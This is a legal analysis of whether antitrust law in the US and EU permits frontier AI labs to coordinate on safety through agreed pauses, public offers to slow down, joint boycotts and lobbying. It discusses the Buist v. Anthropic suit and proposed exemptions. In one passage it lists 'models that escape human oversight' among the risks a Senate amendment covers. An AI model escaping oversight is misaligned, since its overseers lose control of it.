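Competitors can also use joint safety work to do less about safety. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to install pollution controls before a set date and not to seek publicity for their individual progress. The companies had been developing the controls together since the 1950s and sharing the patents. They told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but did so for the 1966 models after the state approved devices from other manufacturers. The carmakers settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to obstruct one another's work on pollution.

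The European Commission brought a similar case in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met for more than five years to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, and each told the others that it wouldn't clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although the technology allowed it. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

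The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck of the tank. That suggests AI labs can agree on a minimum, such as a set of tests that everyone runs, as long as each lab remains free to do more. An understanding that no lab will publish more than a six-page model card, or run more tests than the law requires, would be much like the AdBlue cartel.

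#### Offering to slow down

Anthropic's offer in June 2026 to slow down if other labs verifiably did so was a public statement by one company, and by itself it restrains nobody. But if rivals respond by doing what it proposes, a court could infer an unlawful agreement under *Interstate Circuit*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can also act against an offer to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, with inviting its only major rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had told stock analysts on a call the terms on which the company would stop a price war. Valassis settled. Asking rivals for more safety is very different from asking them for higher prices, but in both cases a company says publicly that it will compete less hard if its rivals do too.

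### Agreeing to pause

An agreed pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treated it as one, the labs would lose without getting to explain why they had paused.

Rival labs might not do much better under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would push engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry couldn't defend a restriction by arguing that competition in its field was dangerous.

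That is uncomfortably close to the labs' argument for pacing, which is that racing one another makes them careless. Safety can still count under the rule of reason. A joint testing programme can make each lab's product better and easier to trust, which benefits customers. But the argument fails when the benefit comes from competing less, as it would with a pause, which is meant to relieve competitive pressure.

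Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the labs. But a lab's lawyers have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation, and that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

He applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed. Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the problem was understood and fixed. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

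- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, the risk is low.
- If the labs sign an agreement to pause, a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so the contracts would function much like an agreement between the labs.

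The features that make a pause credible also prove that there is an agreement. In an assurance game, a lab needs to know that the others have promised to stop, that somebody is checking, and that any lab that cheats will be penalized. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for evidence of the same things to show that the labs had an agreement.

Anthropic and OpenAI could lawfully get some of the benefit by each letting in evaluators such as METR on its own terms. The evaluators would create a legal problem if they passed one lab's confidential launch plans to another, because a go-between can link competitors in a conspiracy, as the cinema manager did.

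### Shutting out a lab that breaks the norm

American dress designers once had almost all the enforcement tools that peer pressure between AI labs lacks. In the 1930s they formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs. Its 176 members refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies. The guild inspected shops, audited its members' books, fined members who broke its rules and ran its own tribunals.

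The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941. It held that the boycott would be illegal even if copying dresses was also illegal, and it objected to companies setting up a private government with its own courts. By that reasoning, labs that jointly punished a competitor for recklessness couldn't defend themselves by proving that the competitor had been reckless.

Later courts have been somewhat more lenient. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a joint refusal to deal has generally been illegal per se only if the companies have market power or control something the victim needs in order to compete. Suppose the leading labs left xAI out of a scheme for sharing jailbreaks until it published better safety tests. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the labs might win if the condition was fair and xAI could easily manage without it. If the labs persuaded the big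 cloud companies to deny xAI computing power, they would probably lose.

A lab acting alone has much more freedom, because a company can usually choose its own customers. Anthropic didn't need anyone's agreement when it cut off some of OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025.

### Asking the government together

Rivals may lobby together for almost anything, including laws that would hurt their competitors. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads ran a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws against long-distance trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to efforts to influence legislation, even when the aim is to damage a competitor. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter to the US government is therefore safe under antitrust law, even though OpenAI helped with the wording.

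Antitrust law protects rivals who jointly ask the government for a law, but not a joint work stoppage to back up the request. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though its target was the government and many people thought the lawyers deserved the money. AI labs that jointly stopped work until Congress passed a safety law would have the same problem.

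Official encouragement also doesn't make an agreement legal. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price. They argued in court that federal officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that only the procedure set by Congress could have given them immunity. The White House accord of September 2026 therefore wouldn't protect a side agreement about speed.

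### Where European law differs

American labs sell in Europe, so an agreement that slowed their products there could break EU law too. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. If a lab receives a rival's confidential plans and carries on competing, European courts presume that it took them into account. The lab can avoid that presumption by publicly distancing itself or reporting the contact. The Commission's 2023 guidelines are more lenient toward genuinely public announcements, but don't rule out that one could form part of a concerted practice.

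EU law is more open to justifications. The treaty allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions: it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than is necessary, and doesn't eliminate competition. In principle any kind of agreement can qualify, so labs could try to defend an agreement to pause, but winning would be hard. They would have to show that it benefited the people who use AI models, and a pause by every frontier lab might eliminate competition, which would be enough to disqualify it.

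The guidelines also contain a chapter on agreements that serve environmental and social goals, and the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. But the maximum fine for breaking EU competition law is 10% of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €2 billion, more than three times the maximum under the AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models.

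### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of four labs spoke in favour of a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. The plaintiffs say that an agreement among the main rivals to improve more slowly makes a subscription worth less (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani, 2026).

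The complaint's second paragraph describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The complaint contains no leaked emails, secret witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. For confirmation, they rely on Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said a few days later that OpenAI's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

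The plaintiffs also use the labs' own caution against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the plaintiffs treat as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They treat Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before starting work as proof that the companies went ahead regardless. The argument is clever but a bit unfair, because a company that asks for legal permission may just have careful lawyers, and Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in OpenAI's safety, which OpenAI can do alone.

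The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is that the alleged acceptance is vague. Musk commented "Dario is right" without saying what SpaceXAI would do or when. Hassabis said the details still needed working through, which suggests the deal wasn't finished. By contrast, the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* received a specific proposal and carried it out. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that subscribers lost anything, because the AI labs kept releasing models through the autumn.

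Lehane's statement is the most useful thing the plaintiffs have, because it points to private talks. If the labs compared ways of testing models in those weeks, the suit should fail, but if they discussed how long to delay the next generation, it becomes serious. The plaintiffs can't demand the labs' internal documents until they persuade a judge that the complaint is plausible, which the telephone customers failed to do.

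Anthropic can say that it acted alone when it decided in November to postpone its next model's pretraining, but the plaintiffs can argue that it was carrying out the plan. If OpenAI now announced a similar delay, the plaintiffs would add it to their complaint. A well-advised lab that wanted to follow Anthropic would first write down its own reasons for delaying.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the labs' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. They also don't object to the labs asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

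The case is at an early stage. By 3 October, the court hadn't certified a class, which it must do before the four plaintiffs can represent other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). No ruling on the substance had made the news by early December.

### The fight over an exemption

American companies have had less government guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against withdrawing them.

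The old guidelines would have helped AI labs only a little. They described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a joint project. A research project generally qualified only if at least three other independent groups could do similar work. Two labs could have met that test, but an alliance of all the frontier labs could not have. The zones also did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

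In the spring of 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The agencies don't seem to have finished the guidance, since antitrust experts were still calling for it in mid-November.

Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) tried a quicker route on 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. They proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill to protect companies that exchange information about serious AI risks (Congressional Record, 2026). These risks include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, models that escape human oversight, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

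The amendment would also cover companies that work together to delay or limit the training or release of AI, if they first send the Attorney General written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the delay. They would not have to wait for approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. "Exclusively" would allow any other purpose only an insubstantial role, which is a hard test to meet for companies that stand to gain when their rivals slow down.

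The amendment rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts in its part on exchanging information, but not in its part on delays. The good-faith test would probably stop most abuses, but a court might still have to decide whether labs could agree to withhold something from a competitor that refused to join a delay.

The Senate left the amendment pending. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. No exemption seems to have become law by mid-November, when experts were still debating whether there should be one.

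By then, political opinion had turned against the idea. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" from the antitrust laws. In September Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His position is consistent with his earlier vote on guidelines, which explain the law rather than suspend it as an exemption would. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

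### Is the law the obstacle?

Felstead argues that uncertainty about antitrust law does harm even where the labs would win in court, because companies avoid cooperation that might be lawful. His best example is that OpenAI and Anthropic left unreleased models out of their 2025 tests. The example is uncertain, because either company could also have wanted to keep its secrets.

He proposes two changes to the law rather than a general exemption. The first would extend the joint research act to cover pauses triggered by a specific danger, under a transparent procedure with a time limit and review. The second would create an exemption modelled on the existing one for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes the argument at greater length.

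Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the experts or say how many it consulted. Several thought the rule of reason could already separate genuine safety work from a cartel. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", as happened in the steel conduit case. The most common view was that the agencies should issue guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

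One expert objected to that as well, arguing that if officials approve a pause because safety outweighs the loss of competition, they are doing the weighing that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids, and other industries will ask for the same treatment. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, since agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

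Guidance such as a business review letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, which the Chamber's summary doesn't mention. A letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do, so it wouldn't have stopped *Buist*. A lab that mainly fears triple damages needs a statute to protect it.

Other critics think the request is dishonest. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". These critics fear that the leading labs would use an exemption to protect their position. Whether they could depends on its terms. If only the three leaders paused, the other labs would catch up. But an exemption that let the leaders draw newcomers into the pause, or cut off those that refused, would keep the leaders in front. Regular private meetings about timing would also give them opportunities to agree on other matters.

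The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives participants a legal defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it for AI safety agreements would answer some of the objections to letting labs police themselves, but the administration would have to be willing, and the current one has accused the labs of trying to shield themselves from competition.

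The critics are right that current law permits most of what labs have done to one another, including public criticism, cross-testing and copying safeguards, so antitrust is a poor excuse for staying silent about a rival's missing tests. Felstead is right about an agreed pause, which a cautious lawyer would advise against today, however good the reasons for it. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified danger thresholds, since obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. Labs would then no longer depend on one another's promises, but he considers such a law the least likely outcome in the near term.
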